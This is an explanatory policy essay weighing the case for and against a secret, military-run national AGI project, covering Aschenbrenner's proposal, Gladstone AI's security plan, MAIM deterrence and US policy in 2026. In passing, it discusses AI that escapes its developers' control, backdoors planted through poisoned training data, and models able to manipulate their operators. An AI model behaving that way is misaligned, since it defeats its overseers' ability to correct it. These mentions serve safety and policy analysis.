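# Closed, military-controlled AGI development: the case for sharing nothing and how it could fail

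## What a closed, military-run AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the best humans at essentially all cognitive work. A handful of private companies lead the attempt to build it, but some strategists argue that the work is too important and too dangerous to leave to them. In the strictest version of their proposal, a state would combine the work into one project under military or intelligence command and share nothing with outsiders. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, backed a looser version in 2024 when it called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Critics argue that a closed project would provoke rivals, leak despite its secrecy, slow the work and escape democratic control.

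The proposal combines three separate choices: how many projects there are, who runs them, and what information they share. A government could fund a single laboratory and have it publish all its safety research. A private company can be as secretive as an intelligence agency, and an army can buy its AI from several competing firms. Someone could therefore object to the secrecy without objecting to having a single project. Decisions about secrecy can also be made file by file, since a good reason to guard one file doesn't justify guarding everything.

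A closed national project is a single, state-controlled AGI effort with a "share none" policy. It releases no model weights, methods, capability results or safety findings, and it gives outsiders no access to its models. This is an extreme case, and a real government might stop well short of it. Many of the objections to it do not apply to milder forms of state control.

*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) contrasts commercial systems with what it calls state-grade ones. A company answers to regulators, customers and public opinion, while a state programme answers to a chain of command, operates behind administrative secrecy, and sets its schedule by geopolitics instead of product launches. These are ideal types, and Max offers no measurements. He also points out that state programmes keep absorbing civilian advances through hiring, reverse engineering and espionage, whatever they themselves release.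 A "share none" policy therefore restricts only what leaves the programme, not what enters it.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Making one takes chips, data, methods and staff. Engineers train the model on a very large body of text, code and images, using many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. At each step, the training program takes a passage, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called model weights, to reduce the error slightly. A further phase of training rewards good answers and completed tasks, which turns a text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or carry out a job.

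The finished product is a file, and whoever copies it has the model, although running it for many users still takes many chips.

Chips, methods and data differ in how easily a thief can steal them or a government can seize them. Chips sit in large buildings with large power lines, so a state can seize them and a saboteur can attack them, but a thief cannot copy them onto a drive. Methods are in code, in notes and in the heads of staff, whom a rival can hire. The unpublished ones, usually called algorithmic secrets, often consist of knowing which of many plausible ideas work at scale. Much of the data comes from the open web, but some comes from expensive labelling work that competitors never see.

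US policy has its own list of these parts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in American defence and intelligence, defines an "AI technology stack" that runs from chips, servers and networks through data pipelines and labelling systems to models, their security measures and the applications built on them. The definition leaves out people, but elsewhere the memorandum offers willing companies government help with vetting personnel, along with threat intelligence and better protection for data centres. The same passage names distillation, a kind of theft in which a rival puts a huge number of questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The rival doesn't need to copy any files, so selling access to a model also gives some of it away.

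### What there is to withhold

Guarding the weights stops a rival from getting the result of an expensive training run just by copying a file. It also lets the developer correct or withdraw the model, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Keeping the algorithmic methods secret protects the project's lead for longer, because a rival who learns them can build the next model, and build it more cheaply, rather than only copy the current one.

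Withholding access keeps adversaries from using the model for hacking, weapons design or ordinary economic gain, and prevents outsiders from distilling it into models of their own. It also denies everyone outside the project the model's benefits.

A project that hides its capability results (measurements of what its models can do) hopes to avoid alarming rivals with its lead or showing them which goals are achievable. The US government already has a partial version of this policy. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directs officials to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

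Safety findings, which cover how models fail and how to keep them under control, are the item on the list that a government would have most reason to exempt from "share none". If a rival state lost control of its AI, so that the AI acted against its developers' intentions in ways they could not correct, the damage could spread beyond that state. There is still a case for secrecy, because publishing a flaw helps people attack systems already in use, and a technique that makes a model easier to steer also makes it more useful to any army.

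A developer can withhold some of these items while sharing others, as the American company Anthropic did in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic kept the weights and gave access only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and patch their own weaknesses. But it let outsiders test the model and publish what they found. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran a later version of the model against two simulated networks. The model broke through one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten.

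The table sets this arrangement beside some others, real and proposed.

| Arrangement | How many projects | Who commands | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developer | More than one | A company or institute | Weights, and so access for anyone; often methods and results too |
| Private laboratory selling access | More than one | A company | Paid access; the results and safety findings it chooses to publish |
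| Laboratory limiting its strongest model | More than one | A company | Access for selected users; chosen results and findings |
| State-supervised industry | More than one | Companies build; officials test, and can delay or stop a release | Access after review; some capability results stay classified |
| Closed national project | One | A military or intelligence agency | Nothing |

Most steps down the table change one thing and leave the rest roughly the same. The step from a supervised industry to a closed national project changes all three at once, so evidence about whether supervision works transfers poorly to the closed project.

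### The United States in December 2026

The United States is now somewhere between leaving it to laboratories to limit their own strongest models and supervising the industry. Most of the change came in May and June 2026.

At the start of 2026, the military planned to buy its AI from vendors. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put vendors' latest models into service within 30 days of public release, and to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. One of his headings was "Competition > Centralized Planning". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", which is relevant to who should command an AGI project.

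By May the department had agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the later national security memorandum. Anthropic was not going to join them. Emil Michael, the undersecretary responsible, said that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single vendor, and that plenty of others would accept the use of their systems for all lawful purposes. The American military was far from commanding the maker of what was then the most capable hacking model in the world, and was refusing, at least in public, to deal with it.

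Mythos nevertheless changed attitudes. In May the Commerce Department announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased systems. Officials then fought over who should do the testing. The National Cyber Director's office wanted a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, which Commerce officials resisted. thezvi also believed, without much confidence, that the government was blocking Anthropic from giving Germany access.

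In May, Trump postponed signing an order on vetting AI models because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological edge, then signed a revised version less than two weeks later, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The main change was a shorter period of early government access. The rejected draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026); the signed order allows up to 30. During that time, officials can examine a model with advanced hacking abilities before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, and they can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary. The order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on it says that government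 should partner with innovators and not "stifle them".

Within days, Trump issued NSPM-11, which directed the defence and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models from many suppliers. It allowed them to develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. Agencies must also ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or alter a system the military depends on. This gives the state firm control over the copies it uses, but not over how companies build the models or whom else they sell to.

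Then, on 12 June, the government showed that it could restrict access to AI models without a licensing system. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers. MeriTalk reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards against hacking and closer cooperation with the government. Officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

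Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two June directives as a turn to a "custodial" stance. That seems a little strong, since one directive is voluntary and the other is largely about buying AI faster. The export order fits the description better, but it did not last, and Fable 5 went back on sale around the world in July. *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, a forum post, had predicted that models above a certain level of general intelligence would end up in a separate tier run through de facto partnerships with the state.

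The newest piece is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Despite its name, it is not a military unit with a laboratory; "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office, and Michael help lead it, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) notes that the vice president and the Treasury secretary are also members.

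The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members decided to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, and Michael agreed to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. They discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton will help oversee a voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". Having an intelligence chief as chair is a step towards security control of the field, but the Force coordinates policy and the companies still build the models.

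There is no public evidence that any government runs a closed national project. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission for AI in science is the nearest American candidate by name, but it is not closed. Officials met 24 technology companies to coordinate it, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Public documents cannot settle whether a secret project exists, because the Pentagon's January strategy has a classified annex and Trump ordered another for NSPM-11. The Pentagon's insistence on receiving commercial models within 30 days of release is indirect evidence against one, since a military with a stronger model of its own would have less reason to insist on this. The evidence is weak because a secret project might serve a few hundred people while three million others still needed commercial models.

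## The case for one closed national project

The best-known case for a national AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that he published two months after OpenAI dismissed him. Congressional advisers and security consultants have since made their own versions. Set out in steps, the full argument is:

1. AGI is near: years away, not decades.
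2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it overrule all rivals.
3. A hostile state, in practice China, is racing for it or soon will be.
4. Private laboratories cannot keep their model weights and algorithmic secrets from that state.
5. Laboratories that compete with one another cut corners on safety.
6. The state must therefore merge the work into one project, secure it and command it.

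The claim that competitors cut corners (premise 5) is the main reason to have only one project. A company that stops for three months to check a model falls behind its competitors, but a single project would have no domestic competitors. The race with China (premise 3) is another reason, because one project could pool the chips and scientists that are now spread across companies.

The reason for state command is AGI's strategic advantage (premise 2). Democracies keep nuclear weapons under elected governments, and a system that could overpower every rival army seems to belong there too. This argument only covers control of the finished system. The military commands bombers that Boeing builds, so it doesn't follow that generals should run the research. Even *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article about winning the AGI race, asks the military profession to advise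 policymakers, a much smaller role than running a project.

The argument for secrecy depends on both the race and the thefts (premises 3 and 4). Together they justify hiding only what would help a rival catch up, such as weights and algorithmic secrets, and they are a poor reason to hide safety findings.

Premise 1, that AGI is near, makes the question urgent but does not favour any particular arrangement. Someone could accept the race and the thefts and still prefer several companies behind government-grade security. The Trump administration accepts the race but has not merged the laboratories. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance", and most of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress a year later, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

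Supporters don't all mean the same thing by a decisive advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "robust military superiority", which is weaker because a country with a superior army may still be unable to disarm a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner means something close to what Bostrom meant.

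He also usually writes about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, where others write about AGI. The difference between the two may be small, since, as the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, an AGI able to do every human task at computer speed would already be superintelligent. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build one or the other.

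### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so both his money and his reputation depended on the forecast.

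Aschenbrenner's forecast extends two trends. The computing power used to train the best models grows about threefold a year, and better algorithms about triple what each unit of it can achieve, so effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. He adds the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027 to produce models that could do the work of an AI researcher.

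That threshold matters because developers can run as many copies of such a model as their chips allow. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers, he argues, could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. If he is right about this "intelligence explosion", a rival that starts a few months behind could fall too far behind to catch up.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what that could mean. The American-led coalition, whose technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. Superintelligence might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as great a military advantage. He thinks such a lead could even let a country find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they could fire.

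In 2024 he rated China's models as at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up. In ten years it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build larger data centres, and it could steal the algorithms.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that protecting algorithmic secrets from theft is more urgent than protecting model weights, because the laboratories were already working out the methods that AGI would need. He estimates that stealing those methods would be worth at least as much to China as a cluster of chips ten times larger. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough. He proposes compartmentalisation, which gives each worker only the information their task requires,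 and close monitoring of the few who know most.

He concedes that private firms can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms do, even though an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their advantage. He therefore expects that AI companies can resist ordinary industrial espionage if they try. But he doubts that any company could resist a state that made the theft its top priority. A government can vet staff intrusively, threaten leakers with prison and defend a data centre with soldiers.

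His list of measures draws on a RAND study of how to protect weights. The measures include data centres with no outside connection, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and a requirement that several people approve code before anyone runs it. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights from a private company even after a crash effort to protect them, and that only something like a government project would reduce the chance of theft to less than 10 percent. Much of the argument depends on that estimate, which readers cannot check.

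Such measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10% slowdown is bad for one company competing with others but does the country little harm. He thinks America would do better to work at 90% of its present pace and keep the results to itself than to work at full speed while others steal everything.

Aschenbrenner also cites the secrecy around early graphite research. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how well graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him, with difficulty, not to publish the result. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the measurement wrong. He had no American figure to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this choice doomed the project. The story supports a "share none" policy better than the rest of the chapter does, because Fermi withheld a single measurement, not a bomb design.

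### The Project

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI laboratories much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the state. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He says this need not be literal nationalisation, "though it might". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls it the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history, which is probably a fair description of who would control the companies, though it is wrong about who would own them.

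In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since the contractors who make parts of nuclear weapons never possess a complete one. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, so that the project isn't kept secret from Congress as the Manhattan Project was.

Aschenbrenner prefers a government to a private company because he fears that a chief executive in sole command of superintelligence could overthrow the state. The company's staff could not stop this by refusing to help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Governments have courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, and in America those checks have lasted more than two centuries. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently referring to the OpenAI board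 that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The comparison somewhat favors the state, since it assumes that all of a government's checks work and that a company has none.

The lead over China is also central to his view of safety, because it gives the project time to be careful. A project two years ahead could take six months to check that its systems were under control, or move a large share of its chips from making models stronger to making them safer, and still finish first, while a project two months ahead could not. On this view, tight security is a safety measure because every theft leaves the project less time for caution.

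He wants to open the project to Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies, modeled on the secret wartime pact under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and give up their own superintelligence projects. Companies would later sell civilian applications, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers.

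Despite his assured tone, Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would be competent, only that the alternative is worse. His main claim is that the project will happen whether people like it or not.

### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to arrive by 2030 and the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has only just begun.

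By Dubach's count, most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track by May 2026, but the political ones were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions, and the democracies had formed no coalition to build AGI. Two forum reviews, both of which relied heavily on AI, give a similarly mixed picture. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) counts revenue as the clearest miss, at $60 billion a year against a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026, although it was written in March, with three months to go. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), from June, grades three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

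The only prediction it grades as wrong is that open-weight models would fade. If anyone can download a model not far behind the best, a rival has less need to steal the best one, and locking down the laboratories protects a shorter lead.

Events have partly tested Aschenbrenner's political forecast. He thought that a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that could hack critical systems on its own, would push Washington towards a Manhattan Project. Claude Mythos Preview was fairly close to that. The government responded with voluntary testing, an export order that lasted less than three weeks, and a task force. It is far more involved than it was in 2024, but it hasn't started the project he described, which counts somewhat against his claim that one is inevitable.

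### The commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the idea reached Congress in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commission members approved. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

The commission proposed two tools. The first was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. A company deciding whether to build a data centre wants to know that its customer will still have a budget when it opens.

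The second was a "DX rating", granted by the secretary of defense, for items in the AI supply chain. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rating marks programmes of the highest national priority. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so if transformers or chips were scarce, the AGI programme would get them first.

Despite the name, the recommendation describes something closer to a subsidised industry than to a closed national project. It has no provision for merging the laboratories, keeping their results secret or putting researchers under military command, and it doesn't mention safety. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, was similarly mild. Its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* suggested "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project but called for conservative spending.

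### Gladstone AI's plan

Someone would still have to work out how to run a national project. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year on that question for their firm, Gladstone AI, and interviewed more than 100 people for *America's Superintelligence Project*, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. They broadly favour a project, but most of their findings are discouraging for anyone who wants to start one soon.

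In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces operators. One of them described an attack costing about $20,000 that would disable a $2 billion facility, and the site's own head of security thought that repairs would take six months to a year. (The published version leaves out the method. Cheap additions to the building would block the simplest variants.)

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. AI servers contain a small chip that monitors temperature and power, keeps running when the server is off, and has privileged access to the hardware. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of these chips, which makes it an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, some of which could serve as back doors for sabotage. Moving these supply chains to America or its allies would take years, so a project that began in a hurry could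 be built with compromised parts.

Security at the laboratories also looked poor. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that two flaws, which together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable weights undetected, went unfixed for months. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. They advise planners to assume that China already knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets, in which case a lockdown would protect only future discoveries. These claims come mostly from anonymous interviews, and outsiders cannot check the redacted passages.

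They worried as much about losing control of a superintelligence as about theft. They discussed the risk with 12 current or former laboratory researchers, who typically put the chance of losing control at between 10% and 80%. Espionage makes this risk worse, because an enemy who tampered with the training data could leave a hidden back door in the finished model, and America might then build a weapon that someone else controlled.

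They recommend a public-private partnership rather than a military laboratory. The companies would keep doing the research, while officials supervised security, control of the AI and the chain of command. This is because most of the specialists consulted, including people inside government, thought the state would run such a project badly from day to day. The Energy Department would oversee the project, with help from the Pentagon's research agency, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the CIA.

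Funding would be divided the same way. Investors would keep paying for stronger models in exchange for a share of the profits, and the state would pay for the security and oversight that investors have little reason to fund. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and Congress was unlikely to match that.

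The project would need a new data centre in a remote area, because the teams studying whether existing ones could be upgraded had tentatively concluded that they couldn't. It would also need faster and more thorough background checks than the government's ordinary ones. Harris and Harris admit that strict vetting would exclude some of the best researchers, many of whom come from abroad.

Several leaders with different responsibilities would have to approve any dangerous training run before it began. Researchers who contradicted their managers about safety would have legal protection, and overseers would talk to them directly instead of relying on executives. If a model became persuasive enough to manipulate its operators, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

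The authors also want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI work from the project's first day, because they believe defence alone would fail. They accept that this risks escalation. China could do the same to the American project, and some strategists expect the threat of such sabotage to deter any bid for dominance, an idea known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

The project could not hide its existence. Everyone they consulted agreed that its demand for electricity would reveal it. They also recommend as much transparency and democratic oversight as possible, partly because this would help attract allies. So neither they nor Aschenbrenner defend a full "share none" policy. Their arguments support keeping weights and methods secret. Someone who wanted to withhold everything would also have to argue that even small disclosures help an enemy, as in the graphite story.

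### Fewer holders, fewer chances of misuse

Another argument for state control would apply even if China dropped out of the AGI race. Some AI systems may be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, and the more people have them, the more likely it is that someone will misuse them.

Suppose each holder of an AGI system has the same chance, *p*, of misusing it disastrously in a given year, and that holders act independently. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, an illustrative figure, the yearly risk is 2% with one holder, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty. The risk of accidents grows similarly, since every extra project is another chance of losing control. In practice some holders are more likely to misuse a system than others, and a single bad one could be more dangerous than ten careful ones.

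Aschenbrenner illustrates the point with nuclear weapons. America works hard to keep them from small hostile states, even though its own arsenal would always be larger, because a country doesn't need to win an arms race to do terrible damage. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme. He suspects its main limit is its small number of good scientists, and a stolen AI could supply the equivalent of millions of them.

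Unlike the race argument, this one doesn't depend on AGI giving anyone a decisive advantage. It still applies after a rival has caught up, because a world with two holders of AGI is safer than one with thirty. It applies most strongly to open-weight models.

This argument does little to show who should hold the model. A company can restrict a dangerous model too, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Supporters of a state project also have to argue that companies cannot stop even the weaker thieves. Aschenbrenner had some evidence for this in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety framework used a scale of security levels, and the company placed itself at level 0. By his reading, stopping a state like North Korea would take level 3.

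The two arguments also justify secrecy for different lengths of time. The winner of a race can relax its secrecy afterwards, but the danger of misuse remains, so a government that kept AI secret to prevent misuse might never find a good time to share it. To address this, Aschenbrenner proposes an international bargain like the one over nuclear power, in which countries that give up the dangerous uses share the benefits.

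### What has to be true

Even someone who grants all five premises needs further assumptions about how the project itself would behave.

The case for a closed national project requires AGI to be close enough to justify an emergency effort but far enough away to leave time for construction. If AGI arrives in 2027, a project that began now would probably be too late, because by Harris and Harris's own account it would need a new data centre and parts from supply chains that take years to build.

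The case for a single closed project depends on China racing regardless of what America does. If China would speed up mainly in response to an American project, the project would help to create the threat used to justify it. The case also depends on America being able to turn its lead into lasting power before anyone stole the model, matched it or sabotaged the data centre.

Aschenbrenner's bargain works only if the government's stricter rules reduce leaks and the merged project stays fast. It works if security slows the project by 10%, but it may not if security halves its pace or the best researchers decline to move to the desert.

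The leaders must then use the lead to work on safety. Merging the laboratories removes domestic competition, but the race with China remains and could push one project to cut corners just as it pushes several. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines the US government taking direct control of AGI development and proposes seven features to reduce the risks. This suggests that safety would need to be deliberately designed into the project, because centralisation alone would not provide it.

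Finally, the people in charge must go on obeying courts and elections after they acquire a system that might let them ignore both.

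## The case that a bid for monopoly defeats itself

Aschenbrenner expects China to spend the race building data centres and stealing secrets. Some critics who accept most of his premises think China would also try to stop the American project by force. They argue that if superintelligence would let one country disarm all the others, the others have a strong reason to attack before anyone finishes building it.

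### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper starts from the position of a state that is losing the race. If its rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival may be able to neutralise the losing state's nuclear weapons and dictate terms to it indefinitely. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, including the losing state.

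Promises from the leader wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the theory, point out that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that its superintelligence was for peaceful purposes. The losing state couldn't wait and see either, because once the system exists it may be too late to respond.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the losing state's options as an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a warning and a chance to back down.

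Hendrycks and Khoja also think sabotaging a project is easier than protecting it. A frontier project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is so fragile, they say, that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A project that tried to fix all of this quickly would fall behind its competitors.

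A state that expects sabotage has less reason to bid for a monopoly. This standoff is called MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff over AI to need upkeep, as the nuclear one did. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other. For AI, they want states to make clear which projects they would sabotage and to develop better cyberattacks, so that they wouldn't need missiles. They also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could confirm that a project was keeping to agreed limits without revealing its code. Eventually rivals might build joint off-switches. States would still have to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists,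 since deterrence works only on people who respond to threats.

The United States has not adopted MAIM. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, says that a national AI deterrence strategy would fill a "significant gap", but the strategy it describes would deter attacks on American AI, with punishments that could include sanctions. MAIM would require Washington to accept that its most ambitious projects will remain open to attack, which is much harder to sell to Congress.

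### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made in the case for racing: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with their own survival. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be disastrous, because the racer would have to survive three dangers in a row: a war, a loss of control and a concentration of power at home.

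The danger of war comes from the threat to nuclear deterrence. China and Russia are safe from conquest because they could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so a project that might remove that ability threatens their survival. They might therefore risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, betting that the United States would not start a nuclear war in response.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racer to avoid this. Its adversaries might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to beat them. The racer might hide its progress, but its construction, electricity use, suppliers and researchers' movements would probably give it away. Or its adversaries might hold off because they thought they could win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan needs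 both a long lead and no war, and if this argument is right, it is unlikely to get both.

Secrecy creates a similar dilemma. China can keep pace with the project if its spies can get in, but if they can't, it loses its most peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Better security could therefore make war more likely, a risk that Aschenbrenner's plan for locking down the laboratories leaves out.

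If AGI would give its makers a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system that could defeat every foreign army could defeat its makers' army too. It would probably also have to improve very quickly, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. Rapid improvement would leave researchers less time to work out how to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely if the assumptions behind racing are true.

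Finally, the few people who control the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Supporters of racing could accept all this and still say they have no choice. They tend to see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer that nobody raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects the other to. The table compares Katzke and Futerman's payoffs with those that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes to supporters of racing. The numbers are illustrative, and the two columns use different scales.

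| What happens | Payoff to a state in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to a state in the trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the rival in the trust dilemma holds back with probability *q*. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better whenever *q* is greater than one in nine. The worse a race would be, the less trust a state needs to stay out of it, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

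Their conclusion depends on the second row of the table. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence, and that thought China would never dare to attack, would rank racing alone as the best outcome and be back in a prisoner's dilemma. The assumptions behind the race don't quite rule this out, because they give China a motive to attack without guaranteeing that it will, and they leave open how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

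### Why racing adds to the danger

Aschenbrenner hopes to spend part of America's lead on making sure its AI does what its developers intend. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would address only one of several dangers. An obedient AGI could still help a small group seize power, or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Rapid change could disrupt one part of society after another until they broke down together. People might also hand over more and more decisions to obedient AI systems because their competitors were doing so, until humans had little say. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which move slowly however fast the research goes, and a secret project would make the debate harder.

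Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines safety research itself. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a project that can't risk stopping when a model fails them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. One objection is that stronger models help with safety research, both as subjects and as assistants, so slowing down would delay that work too. They acknowledge this but think the time spent at each level of ability matters more.

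They then revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Because of the dangers, they lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1. Because a lead might not bring domination, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when neither side races. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But under these payoffs, a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so it still has no reason to hold back.

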